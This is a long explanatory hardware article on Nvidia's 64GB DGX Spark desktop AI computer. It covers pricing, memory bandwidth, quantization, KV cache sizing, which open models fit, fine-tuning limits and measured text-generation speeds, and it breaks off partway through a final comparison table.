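# Nvidia's 64GB DGX Spark at $4,999: what it runs, how fast, and why it costs what it does

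## What Nvidia announced and what the machine is

The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for running AI models in an office or at home. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in AI data centres, released it in October 2025 with 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory. On 2 October 2026, Nvidia announced a 64GB version starting at $4,999, with sales to begin on 23 October. Acer, Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HP and MSI offer it. HardverFokusz.hu's *Érkezik az Nvidia olcsóbb DGX Spark platformja* (2026, in Hungarian) and CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA、ローカルAIマシン「DGX Spark」に64GB版。4999ドルから、2台連結で128GBに* (2026, in Japanese) list all six makers. Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026) omits HP, probably by oversight. The 128GB version is still on sale, and its price has risen to about $7,000.

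According to its product page, Nvidia offers the 64GB configuration only through partner manufacturers, which put Nvidia's chip into their own cases and sell the machines under their own names. Dell's version is the Dell Pro Max with GB10, which Funk lists at $4,999 with 64GB. The seller provides support, so owners take hardware faults to a company such as Dell or Asus, not to Nvidia. Lenovo makes a 128GB version but is not among the six partners that sell the 64GB one.

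### From Project DIGITS to the DGX Spark

Nvidia first showed the machine, then called Project DIGITS, in January 2025 at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* reports that Nvidia presented it together with the GB10, the chip inside every DGX Spark. Nvidia renamed it DGX Spark in March 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia DGX Spark now available for $3,999* (2025). The new name made it part of DGX, Nvidia's line of AI servers, which includes machines that fill a rack, although the Spark is only the size of a thick paperback.

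Nvidia planned to start selling the DGX Spark in May 2025, but the company and its partners began sales together on 15 October, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15* reported. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, handed the first unit to Elon Musk at SpaceX. heise online's *Mini-PCs* noted that such handovers have become a custom at Nvidia, with OpenAI receiving the first DGX-1 server in 2016. Seven makers, including Lenovo, had versions at or near the launch.

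In its review of that first model, HotHardware listed the 128GB of fast memory, more than any consumer graphics card had, among the machine's main strengths. It also warned that the DGX Spark would not replace a separate graphics card for work that needs less memory. The 64GB version has the same chip but half the memory.

### Who wants an AI computer on a desk

Most people use AI models over the internet. Their questions go to a data centre, where a company's computers run the model and send back the answer. Local AI means running the model on a machine the user owns. It only works with open models, which anyone can download, such as those in the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families.

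Privacy is the reason buyers give most readily. *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a purchase by OpenFaaS Ltd, a small software company. Ellis points out that the provider of a cloud model receives whatever a user types, from idle chat to business plans. Many providers keep the exchanges to improve their models, and even if a customer opts out, the provider may hold them for up to 30 days. A model running in the office sends no data out, as long as it doesn't call on outside services. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) makes the same case for the RTX Spark, a similarly named line of Windows PCs, but says only that running a model locally keeps *locally processed* files on the PC. If the user's software passes a hard question on to a cloud model, the provider still receives it.

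Cloud providers also charge for use, commonly by the token, the unit in which models read and write text, often a short word or part of one. A person who asks ten questions a day pays little. The bill grows with agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself, reading files, running commands and checking the results, sometimes for hours. An agent can use a great many tokens overnight. Nvidia now markets the DGX Spark as a "Desktop Agent Computer" that can stay on all the time, and after buying it the owner pays only for electricity. Whether this is cheaper than the cloud depends on how many hours the machine is busy, which Nvidia leaves buyers to work out.

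The third group of buyers is developers, the original audience. In 2025, Constellation Research described a developer building and testing a model on the DGX Spark, then uploading it to the cloud for real use. That is easier when the DGX Spark and the data centre run the same software, which gives Nvidia an advantage that does not appear in chip comparisons. This matters much less to someone who only wants to chat with a model and will never rent an Nvidia server.

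OpenFaaS already owned a faster alternative to the DGX Spark, a professional graphics card (an RTX 6000 Pro) running a mid-sized Qwen model. In Ellis's experience, that model was quick and focused but needed careful handling, while larger models on the linked DGX Sparks worked more slowly but could explore a problem largely unsupervised. The company began with two machines. Ellis calls the purchase of two more "painful and hard to justify", but the four together have enough memory to hold models too large for any single consumer card.

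### Parameters, unified memory and the difference between size and speed

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers. Each of these numbers is a parameter, and the developer sets them by training the model on large amounts of text. Model names often give the count: "27B" means 27 billion parameters. In a common format each one takes up two bytes, so a 27B model fills

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54GB

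before it has read a single word. There are ways to store the numbers more compactly, and owners of small machines lean on them heavily. But the basic constraint is simple enough. To run well, a model has to fit in memory that the chip can read quickly.

An ordinary desktop PC has two separate pools of memory, one for the main processor and one on the graphics card, whose processor does most of the arithmetic in AI work. A PC with plenty of main memory can still run a large model badly, because the model does not fit on the card and data moves slowly between the two pools. The DGX Spark has unified memory, a single pool that both processors use. Nvidia also describes the pool as coherent, which means that when one processor changes something in memory, the other can read the new data without it having to be copied.

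The operating system, the user's programs and the model all share the same 64GB of memory. The 54GB model above leaves 10GB for everything else, including its record of the conversation. The same overhead hardly matters on a 128GB machine.

Memory capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes (GB), and it determines which models the machine can run. Memory bandwidth is a separate property, measured as how many gigabytes the chip can read from memory each second (GB/s). It largely determines how fast a model generates text, because for every new token the chip has to read the parameters the model uses. At the DGX Spark's 273GB/s, reading a full 64GB takes about 0.23 seconds (64 ÷ 273), and reading 128GB takes twice as long.

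It might seem that halving the memory would halve the bandwidth too. It need not, and the reason lies in how the figure comes about. The memory in a DGX Spark is LPDDR5X, a low-power type that is also common in phones and laptops. In its specifications for the 128GB model NVIDIA gives a 256-bit connection between chip and memory, which carries 32 bytes at a time. To reach 273GB/s, the memory has to make about 8.5 billion such transfers each second:

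32 bytes × 8.53 billion per second ≈ 273GB/s

HardverFokusz.hu lists the 64GB model's memory bandwidth as 273GB/s, the same as the older model. This suggests that Nvidia kept the same number of memory chips and halved the capacity of each, since removing half of the chips would have narrowed the memory connection and reduced bandwidth. The figure comes from one brief report and may have been copied from the older specification. However, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) also describes the new model in general terms as "Less memory, lower price, otherwise identical". If that is right, a model small enough for both versions should generate text at about the same speed on either.

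### The hardware and the software

The GB10 combines a main processor and a graphics processor in one package. The main processor has 20 Arm cores, ten built for speed (Cortex-X925) and ten for energy efficiency (Cortex-A725). Nearly all phones use Arm designs, but most desktop PCs use Intel or AMD processors, and programs written for those need an Arm version to run properly on the GB10. The graphics processor is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 1 petaFLOP, or a million billion calculations per second. That is a peak figure for arithmetic on four-bit numbers, the least precise format the chip is meant for, and everyday work will run below it.

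Nvidia's own 128GB unit measures 150 by 150 by 50.5 millimetres, according to the company's launch notice, *DGX Spark Available October 15*. It has Wi-Fi, four USB-C sockets and a socket for a wired office network. Unusually, it also has a ConnectX-7 network adapter, a server component, with two more ports that Nvidia rates at up to 200 gigabits per second each. These are mainly for linking two DGX Sparks so that a model too big for one can run across both. Funk expects the ports to matter most to buyers of the 64GB version, who will run out of memory sooner.

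| | 64GB version | 128GB version |
|---|---|---|
| Unified memory | 64GB LPDDR5X | 128GB LPDDR5X |
| Memory bandwidth | 273GB/s (press report) | 273GB/s |
| Chip | GB10: 20 Arm cores, Blackwell graphics | the same |
| Peak AI arithmetic | up to 1 petaFLOP at four bits | the same |
| Fast network ports | two, up to 200 gigabits per second each | the same |
| Operating system | DGX OS | DGX OS |
| Storage | no figure from Nvidia | 4TB in Nvidia's own unit |
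| Sellers | six partner manufacturers | Nvidia and partners, including Lenovo |

DGX OS is Nvidia's version of Linux, built on Ubuntu, a free operating system, and it matches what runs on the company's larger DGX machines. It runs common research tools such as PyTorch and Jupyter notebooks, as well as Nvidia's own packages, including NeMo, for fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on the user's own data). It also runs OpenShell, which is for agents. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) describes OpenShell as a runtime that keeps agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system with strict limits on what they can touch. Some such barrier is needed because an agent running on the owner's machine can delete private files, even though it may keep them away from a cloud company.

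Many owners will never plug a screen into the DGX Spark. NVIDIA Sync, a small program for the owner's everyday laptop, connects to the machine over the network, shows how busy it is and opens code editors on it. Among the additions in the October 2026 announcement, HardverFokusz.hu mentions a Cluster Assistant, which automates linking several machines, and a Model Launcher, which connects a model on the DGX Spark to OpenCode, a coding agent.

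Nvidia's product page could mislead buyers of the 64GB DGX Spark. Nvidia advertises the machine there for running models of up to 200 billion parameters and fine-tuning models of up to 70 billion, but the page now covers both memory sizes and gives no separate figure for the 64GB version. The 200 billion figure dates from the launch notice of October 2025, when every DGX Spark had 128GB.

### Is the storage halved too?

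The drive stores models until the owner starts one and the computer loads it into memory. Nvidia lists a 4TB drive in its specifications for the 128GB unit, but reports conflict on the 64GB version. According to The Register's 2 October headline, both storage and memory are halved, which would mean 2TB if the starting point is Nvidia's own unit. Kampman's description, "otherwise identical", suggests that storage is not cut, and Funk reports Nvidia as saying that the new version keeps all the other features of the old one. Nvidia's product page doesn't list a drive size for either version.

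The drive size probably varies by model, because the partners have picked their own drives from the start. In October 2025, Particle.news' *Nvidia Starts Shipping DGX Spark With Orders Opening Oct. 15*, a machine-written digest and so weak evidence, described the partners' versions as the same computer with different cases, cooling and drives, with Asus's starting at 1TB. If so, "otherwise identical" could be true of the GB10 and its network ports even if a particular 64GB model ships with a smaller drive. This remains unconfirmed, so a buyer comparing two offers at $4,999 would need to check the drive in each.

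A small drive is less of a problem than limited memory. Even 1TB has room for about eighteen models the size of the 54GB example, and the drive is a plug-in M.2 module, so a larger one can in principle replace it. Makers solder LPDDR5X memory to the board, so buyers can't expand the 64GB later.

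## Which AI models fit in 64GB

Four things share a DGX Spark's memory while it runs a model. The model's parameters, or weights, take up the most. The KV cache, which stores data about the text already processed, grows with every token. The program that runs the model needs working space for intermediate results, and the operating system and other programs need some memory too.

AI models can't use quite all of the 64GB. On the 128GB version, programs have 121.7 GiB to work with, according to *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a compressed model that a user made and ran on a DGX Spark. Manufacturers write "GB" on memory but count it in GiB, units of 1.074 billion bytes, so about 6.3 of the 128 GiB is unavailable before any program starts. If the 64GB version loses the same amount, 57.7 GiB remains, or about 62GB in the ordinary gigabytes (a billion bytes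 each) used for model sizes here, though the smaller machine may lose less.

### Fewer bits per parameter

The size of a model's weights follows from a short formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release their models at 16 bits per parameter, so a 27B model takes 54GB. Quantization reduces the size of a finished model by storing its parameters in fewer bits. The same model takes 27GB at 8 bits and 13.5GB at 4 bits. Quantization requires no further training, but it rounds the parameters, which can make the model worse.

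NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit format, and the Blackwell graphics processor in the GB10 can calculate with it directly. Each number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, which allow only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A model's weights are usually small fractions, so NVFP4 groups them into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale factor. The chip multiplies each stored number by its block's scale factor to recover the weight.

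Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. Dividing it by a scale factor of 0.02 gives 6, the largest number the format can hold. The other fifteen weights are then rounded to the nearest of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.12, positive or negative. A weight of 0.052 becomes 0.06, an error of about 15%. Small blocks limit rounding error because an unusually large weight forces coarse rounding only on the fifteen others in its block.

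Each scale factor takes 8 bits. Spread over 16 weights, that adds half a bit to each:

4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per parameter

Going from 16 bits to 4.5 saves 72% of the memory, close to the "up to 70%" that NVIDIA advertises. Going from 8 bits to 4.5 saves 44%, close to the roughly 40% in NVIDIA's developer material.

Most real files are larger than this because people who convert models leave the more sensitive parts at higher precision. The Qwen3.8-27B file on Hugging Face keeps several parts at 16 bits, including the one that processes images and the tables that translate between tokens and numbers. Conversion shrank the model from 55.6GB to 20.6GB, or about 6 bits per parameter. FriendliAI (2026) converted some layers of the same model that the Hugging Face user left unconverted, and *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, tested a file that mixes 4-bit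 and 8-bit layers. Because files labeled "NVFP4" can differ in this way, a buyer still has to check the file size.

Larger models come closer to the ideal. The NVFP4 file of GLM 5.3, a model with 753 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up about 470GB, according to NVIDIA (2026). That works out at 5 bits per parameter:

470 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 753 billion = 4.99

Another forum post, *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark*, gives 75.6GB for a model with 122 billion parameters, which is also 5 bits.

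### The KV cache

A language model generates one token at a time, using the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To do this, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter, and the values hold the information it takes from them. Recomputing the keys and values at every step would waste a lot of time, so the software stores them in the KV cache.

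The cache needs this much memory for each token:

bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A model has many layers, and in each attention layer several "heads" look back in parallel. The head size is the length of each list that a head stores.

Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model team, publishes the figures for Qwen3.8-27B, which it released in August 2026. The model has 64 layers, but only 16 of them use full attention. Each of those has 4 KV heads with a head size of 256. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

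2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

The model can handle 262,144 tokens without special settings, roughly the length of two novels. A cache for that much text takes 17.2GB and the weights take 20.6GB, for a total of 37.8GB. The machine can therefore run the model at its full normal length, with about 24GB of the estimated 62GB left for working space, the operating system and other programs.

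The cache takes 17.2GB largely because only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which condenses earlier text into a record of fixed size. If all 64 layers used full attention, the cache would need 68.7GB, more than the estimated 62GB that programs can use. Owners can also quantize the cache. Storing it at 8 bits per number, as FriendliAI does, halves it to 8.6GB.

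Agents need long caches. According to Blockchain News's summary of a post by Nvidia, they usually handle 30,000 to 120,000 tokens, and complex requests can reach 250,000. For Qwen3.8-27B, that means between 2GB and 8GB of cache in ordinary use and about 16GB at 250,000 tokens. Agents working at the same time each need their own cache, so four at 120,000 tokens would take 31.5GB, which still fits beside the weights. Four at 250,000 would take 65.5GB, which fits only if the owner stores the cache at 8 bits.

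The cache holds more than the visible conversation because, by default, Qwen3.8-27B writes out its reasoning before it answers and keeps the reasoning from earlier messages. For difficult agent tasks, Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, which is the model's normal limit for all text. Special settings raise that limit to 1 million tokens, though Qwen warns that they may hurt performance on shorter texts. A million tokens would need 65.5GB of cache at 16 bits, or 32.8GB at 8 bits.

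Instructions written for the 128GB version may cause problems on the 64GB version because vLLM, a popular program for running models, reserves a fixed share of the machine's memory when it starts. The Hugging Face page for Qwen3.8-27B recommends a share of 0.35, which is about 43 GiB on the larger machine but only about 20 GiB on the smaller one. The model's weights alone take 19.2 GiB. Reserving 43 GiB on the 64GB version would require a share of about 0.74.

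### Can it run a model with 100 billion parameters?

Nvidia claims that one 64GB machine can run models of up to 100 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights of such a model take

100 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 56.25GB

This leaves 7.75GB of the nominal 64GB for everything else. Programs can use only an estimated 62GB, which leaves less than 6GB, and the operating system needs part of that. A model with a cache as compact as Qwen3.8-27B's might have room for a short conversation, particularly if the owner connects from a laptop and runs nothing else on the machine, but it would have little room for an agent.

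A 100-billion-parameter model stored at 5 bits per parameter, as in the GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.5-122B files, needs 62.5GB for its weights alone. It will either fail to load or leave too little memory to be useful. Nvidia's claim therefore holds only for short texts and files that store nearly every parameter in 4 bits. The owner could also choose a format with fewer than 4 bits, but that would reduce accuracy further.

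The 100 billion parameters claimed for the 64GB version are half the 200 billion in NVIDIA's datasheet for the 128GB version. HotHardware noted that the larger claim applies only to models in NVFP4. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights of a 200-billion-parameter model take 112.5GB, which in theory leaves more than 15GB free on the larger machine. The 64GB version would have half as much left, but its operating system needs the same amount of memory, so its claim is harder to meet.

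Elsewhere, Nvidia has been more cautious. In January 2026, when every DGX Spark had 128GB, it described the machine as suited to 100-billion-parameter models. Blockchain News gives 120 billion as Nvidia's limit for a single 128GB machine. Futurum Group's *Can NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Make Home AI a Relief Valve* reports that Nvidia cites 120-billion-parameter models with up to 1 million tokens of text for the RTX Spark, which also has up to 128GB. Halved for a 64GB machine, these figures would be 50 to 60 billion parameters.

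Setting aside 10GB for the system, working space and a modest cache leaves 52GB for weights, enough for 83 billion parameters at 5 bits each. So about 80 billion parameters is a realistic upper limit for one 64GB machine, and 50 to 60 billion is safer for agents that read a lot.

### Which current models fit

Few of the newer open models come near that limit. The table lists five from 2026, with sizes estimated at 5 bits per parameter where no file size was at hand.

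| Model | Parameters | Size in NVFP4 | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 20.6GB | 64GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | about 19GB | 64GB |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | about 74GB | 128GB only |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | about 173GB | neither |
| GLM 5.3 | 753 billion | 470GB | neither |

NVIDIA confirms two of these results in its August 2026 round-up of open models. It says Laguna S 2.1, a coding model from Poolside AI, runs on a single DGX Spark, which at the time had 128GB, and Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, needs two. Even at 4.5 bits per parameter, Laguna would take 66GB, too much for the 64GB version.

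Inkling-Small is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters for each token. That reduces the work per token, but the machine must still keep all 276 billion in memory because the next token may need different ones. Whether the model fits therefore depends on its total parameter count.

The language models in the round-up whose size Nvidia gives have either at most 30 billion parameters or at least 118 billion. Mistral Small 4, which Nvidia also recommends for the DGX Spark, has 119 billion. The 64GB version has far more memory than the smaller models need, but slightly too little for models of around 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b doesn't fit either, since it takes 65.9 GiB (71GB) on a DGX Spark according to *Chapter 4*, part of an online course. The same course lists Llama 3.3 70B at 39.8 GiB (43GB), so it would fit, but Meta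 released that model in 2024.

The spare memory lets an owner keep Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning loaded together in about 40GB, using one for hard tasks and the other for quick ones. The owner can also run a smaller model at 8 bits instead of 4, which avoids most of the rounding. Long texts and several simultaneous agents also use up memory quickly.

### Fine-tuning needs more memory

Because fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the computer has to store much more than it does to run the model. For every parameter it calculates a gradient, a number that shows which way to adjust the parameter. The usual training method also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages of its past gradients. A common setup needs

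2 (parameter) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (precise copy) + 8 (two averages) = 16 bytes per parameter

At this rate, Qwen3.8-27B would need 432GB. The 62GB in the smaller DGX Spark would be enough for fewer than 4 billion parameters, and training also has to store each layer's intermediate results, which a computer can discard when it is only running the model. In practice, the limit for full fine-tuning is about 3 billion parameters on one 64GB machine and only about twice that on the 128GB version.

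Most owners would use LoRA, which needs less memory because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. Training 200 million additional parameters takes only about 3GB at 16 bytes each, but the original model must also be in memory. At 16 bits, Qwen3.8-27B takes 55.6GB, which leaves too little room for training. The owner would have to quantize the model before applying LoRA, a combination known as QLoRA, which fits comfortably.

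NVIDIA advertises fine-tuning for models of up to 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits, a model that size takes 140GB, which is too much even for the 128GB version, and one of NVIDIA's guides spreads the fine-tuning over two machines. Quantized to 4 bits, Llama 3.3 70B would leave about 19GB free on the 64GB version. That may be just enough for QLoRA with short training texts, but it would take a test on the actual machine to confirm. Laguna S 2.1 and the other models in the 120-billion-parameter class can't be fine-tuned on the 64GB version because their weights alone don't fit.

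### Are the models that fit good enough?

Nvidia defends the smaller memory by arguing that buyers no longer need such large models, because open models with 26 to 35 billion parameters are now good enough for local agents that write code or do research. When Qwen3.8-27B came out, Nvidia said the model offered "frontier-quality" coding agents, meaning they could compete with the best models available.

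Small models have improved quickly. Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.6-27B beat its own Qwen3.5-397B on every major coding benchmark. The margin on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, was only 77.2 to 76.2, but the larger model has almost 15 times as many parameters and would need more than 220GB in NVFP4. The current model, Qwen3.8-27B, is the same size as Qwen3.6-27B but scored 42.2 on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, up from its predecessor's 13.3.

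Qwen also compared the new model with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open model from Meta, and with Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from Anthropic. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 73.0 | 51.7 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 61.7 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
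| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole project from a description | 42.3 | no score | 47.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 84.3 | 65.9 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 89.2 | 83.5 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 30.8 | 22.0 | 40.0 |

These are remarkable scores for a model that fits in 21GB, but Qwen produced them itself, and some of the comparisons favor its model. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks and retested the other models, but used Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. Four benchmarks in Qwen's coding category include a score for Opus 4.6. Qwen3.8-27B wins two of them, SWE-bench Pro and a test Qwen designed in-house, and Opus 4.6 wins the other two. Opus 4.6 was also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Nvidia's round-up from the same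 month mentions Opus 4.8.

There is less independent evidence. Qubrid reports that Qwen3.8-27B, at its maximum reasoning effort, scores 52 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. According to OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark*, that score puts it first among open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. This supports choosing Qwen3.8-27B for a 64GB machine, but the ranking doesn't measure how much better the large models are.

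Qwen set the model's reasoning effort to the highest level by default, so it thinks for a very long time before it answers. In *Bench maxed*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user complained that this makes the scores look good while Qwen leaves out the time and tokens they took. Another user replied that the model was simply better and called the first 12 hours with it "life changing". Both may be right. Long reasoning is a legitimate way to get better answers, but someone with a single small machine needs the time and memory for it. Lowering the effort doesn't always help, as the model may then make more mistakes and have to try again, according to Qwen.

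The case is stronger for coding than for research. Qwen3.8-27B falls furthest behind Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on knowledge, and a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. An agent that can search the web or the owner's files can make up for some of this. The model completed only 20.4% of the long professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam on the first attempt, though that is about twice as many as Qwen3.6-27B.

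Nvidia's argument also depends on one unusually good model, Qwen3.8-27B. Muse Glimmer is slightly larger but scores about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Pro and 21 points lower on Terminal-Bench. At OpenFaaS, Ellis found that a mid-sized Qwen model needed careful handling while larger models could work largely unsupervised, which suggests that the bigger models still had an advantage in daily use. A 64GB machine looks sufficient for a programmer who gives an agent well-defined tasks and checks the results, but it is a riskier purchase for someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight with a vague task.

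### What quantization costs in accuracy

Qwen publishes its benchmark scores for the original model, which uses 16 bits per parameter and takes up 55.6GB. That version barely fits on the 64GB machine, so most owners will run a quantized one, which may not perform as well.

The loss seems small at 8 bits. The description of Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*, an 8-bit version of the model, calls its results "nearly identical" to the original's. For 4 bits, Nvidia says that NVFP4 compresses models "without losing intelligence", and it makes a similar claim about the NVFP4 version of Laguna S 2.1. It gives no measurements for either claim, and it has an obvious interest in a format that only its own recent chips can run at full speed. The user who converted Qwen3.8-27B to NVFP4 for Hugging Face calls the conversion lossy, did not compare its quality with the original's, and advises people to test it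 on their own work.

Rounding errors could matter more for agents than for chat, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. For illustration, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 200 steps without an error about 82% of the time. If its accuracy per step drops to 99.8%, a change too small to notice in a single answer, this falls to about 67%.

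Owners of the 64GB version can avoid much of this risk with Qwen3.8-27B. At 8 bits, its weights take somewhat more than 27GB and a full-length cache adds 17.2GB, for a total of about 45GB. It runs more slowly because the chip has to read more data for every token.

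## How fast one machine produces text

A DGX Spark answers a question in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt and fills the KV cache while the user waits for the first word. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Computing power limits prefill speed and memory bandwidth limits decode speed, so a machine can be fast at one and slow at the other.

### Reading the prompt

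In prefill the chip has the whole prompt in front of it and can work on many tokens at once. It reads a layer's weights from memory, applies them to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and moves on to the next layer. Reading costs little when so many tokens share it, and arithmetic takes up most of the time. Each token needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × prompt tokens

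Dell's *No Cloud Required*, a page about its GB10 machines, gives figures that fit this. The machine processes prompts at 7,991 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B and 803 with Llama 3.1 70B, both at 8 bits per parameter. These speeds imply about 128 trillion operations per second on the small model and 112 trillion on the large one. The rates are close even though one model is almost nine times the size of the other, as one would expect if arithmetic is the limit. Dell's numbers probably come from the launch tests by LMSYS (2025), a group that develops the serving program SGLang, since they cover the same models, format and batch sizes. If so, they were measured on a 128GB machine with the software of October 2025.

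At 120 trillion operations per second, Qwen3.8-27B would read about 2,200 tokens per second. A prompt of 8,192 tokens would take just under 4 seconds. The 120,000 tokens of a busy agent would take nearly a minute, and longer in practice, because the formula leaves out the attention layers' work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Serving software can keep the KV cache from the previous step and process only the new text, so the agent faces the full wait mainly when it starts on a large body of material.

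### Writing the answer

Decode can't work on many tokens of one answer at once, because each new token depends on the one before it. Each reading of the weights therefore serves only one token, which sets a ceiling for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The GB10's memory bandwidth is 273GB/s. That figure is based on a rate of 8,533 million transfers per second, which the retailer Back to the Office confirms in its listing for Dell's 128GB machine, *DELL Pro Max GB10 FCM1253 128 GB LPDDR5x-SDRAM 4 TB SSD*.

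If Qwen3.8-27B took exactly 4.5 bits per parameter in NVFP4, its weights would fill 15.2GB:

273 ÷ 15.2 ≈ 18 tokens per second

Reading those 15.2GB takes 56 milliseconds. In that time the chip could do the arithmetic for about 500 tokens at its peak rate for 4-bit numbers, but it only needs to do enough for one. Faster memory or a smaller model would therefore raise the maximum speed, while a processor twice as powerful would not.

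Real NVFP4 files are larger, so their maximum speeds are lower. Reading all 20.6GB of the Hugging Face user's file for every token would limit the chip to 13 tokens per second. The actual limit is somewhat higher because the file includes parts that aren't used to generate text, such as the one that processes images. The 8-bit version, at roughly 28GB, can't exceed 10 tokens per second.

### A test of the 64GB version

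StorageReview, an American hardware-testing site, published results for Dell's 64GB machine on 25 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026), the machine generated 11.0 tokens per second for one user with Qwen3.8-27B. The test used llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, on DGX OS 7, with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. The model was in Q4_K_M, a common llama.cpp format that averages a little under 5 bits per parameter and reduces the weights to about 17GB.

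A 128GB Dell generated 11.2 tokens per second in an earlier StorageReview test, also with 8,192-token prompts. That is good evidence that the 64GB version keeps the full bandwidth. Without drafting, a technique that gets several tokens out of one pass, a machine that generates 11 tokens per second and reads 17GB for each one must move at least 187GB per second. If Nvidia had halved the width of the memory connection along with the capacity, the machine could move at most about 137GB per second.

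StorageReview also compared the two Dell versions. According to Voltgrid News's summary, they performed equally until the smaller one ran out of memory at 58.8GB. If StorageReview counted in GiB, as Linux tools usually do, the 64GB version loses about 5 GiB to the system, slightly less than the larger version's 6.3 GiB.

Part of the gap between 11 and 18 tokens per second comes from the format, which at 17GB lowers the ceiling to 16. For each token, the chip must also read the KV cache, which is another 0.5 to 0.6GB in a conversation of this length and lowers the ceiling to about 15.5. StorageReview's figure may also include the time spent on the prompt, perhaps 4 of the 93 seconds that 1,024 tokens take at 11 tokens per second. The rest of the gap probably comes from the hardware falling short of its peak, because memory has to pause to refresh its contents and the graphics processor loses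 a little time between operations, many times per token.

The ceiling can also be used to check other people's numbers. Dell's page gives a typical speed of 15 to 25 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits. That model takes up 43GB, so a GB10 can't write more than 6.4 tokens per second with it for one user by ordinary decoding. Dell's figure for a 70B model at 8 bits is 2.7 tokens per second, which suggests about 5 at 4 bits. Drafting might reach the lower end of Dell's range, but Dell doesn't mention it beside the claim, and a buyer shouldn't count on it.

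### Is 11 tokens per second enough?

Eleven tokens per second is fast enough for reading along. Dell counts a token as three-quarters of a word, so that speed is about 500 words a minute, roughly twice as fast as most adults read.

But Qwen3.8-27B reasons before it answers, and each reasoning token takes as long to generate as a token of the answer. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take 15 minutes, and the full 262,144 that Qwen recommends allowing for difficult tasks would take more than six and a half hours. HotHardware's *Dell Pro Max GB10 Review*, which covers a 128GB machine, recommends the computer but lists "Local LLM performance is sluggish" among its drawbacks. The wait will probably bother someone who sits at the machine until it returns a corrected function, though it may not bother an owner who leaves an agent running overnight.

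### Models that read less

Mixture-of-experts models generate text much faster than dense models of similar size. *A new champion among partner LLMs for DGX Spark*, by the Japanese firm Classmethod, compares one of each. Qwen3.6-27B is dense, so it reads all 27 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is larger, but much of it is split into 256 experts and it uses only nine at a time, so it reads about 3 billion parameters per token ("A3B" stands for 3 billion active parameters). By the ceiling formula, it could be about nine times as fast as Qwen3.6-27B in the same format.

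Measured speeds rise by less than that. The blogger tgmerritt tested two such models on a GB10 in May 2026, when every machine had 128GB. The tests used a 512-token coding prompt and one request at a time. The table compares these results, and those from Dell and StorageReview, with the ceiling for each. None of the results used drafting. The ceilings are approximate because they assume a single format for the whole model and leave out the KV cache.

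| Model | Parameters read per token | Format | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 8-bit | 3.9 | 2.7 | 69% | 128GB |
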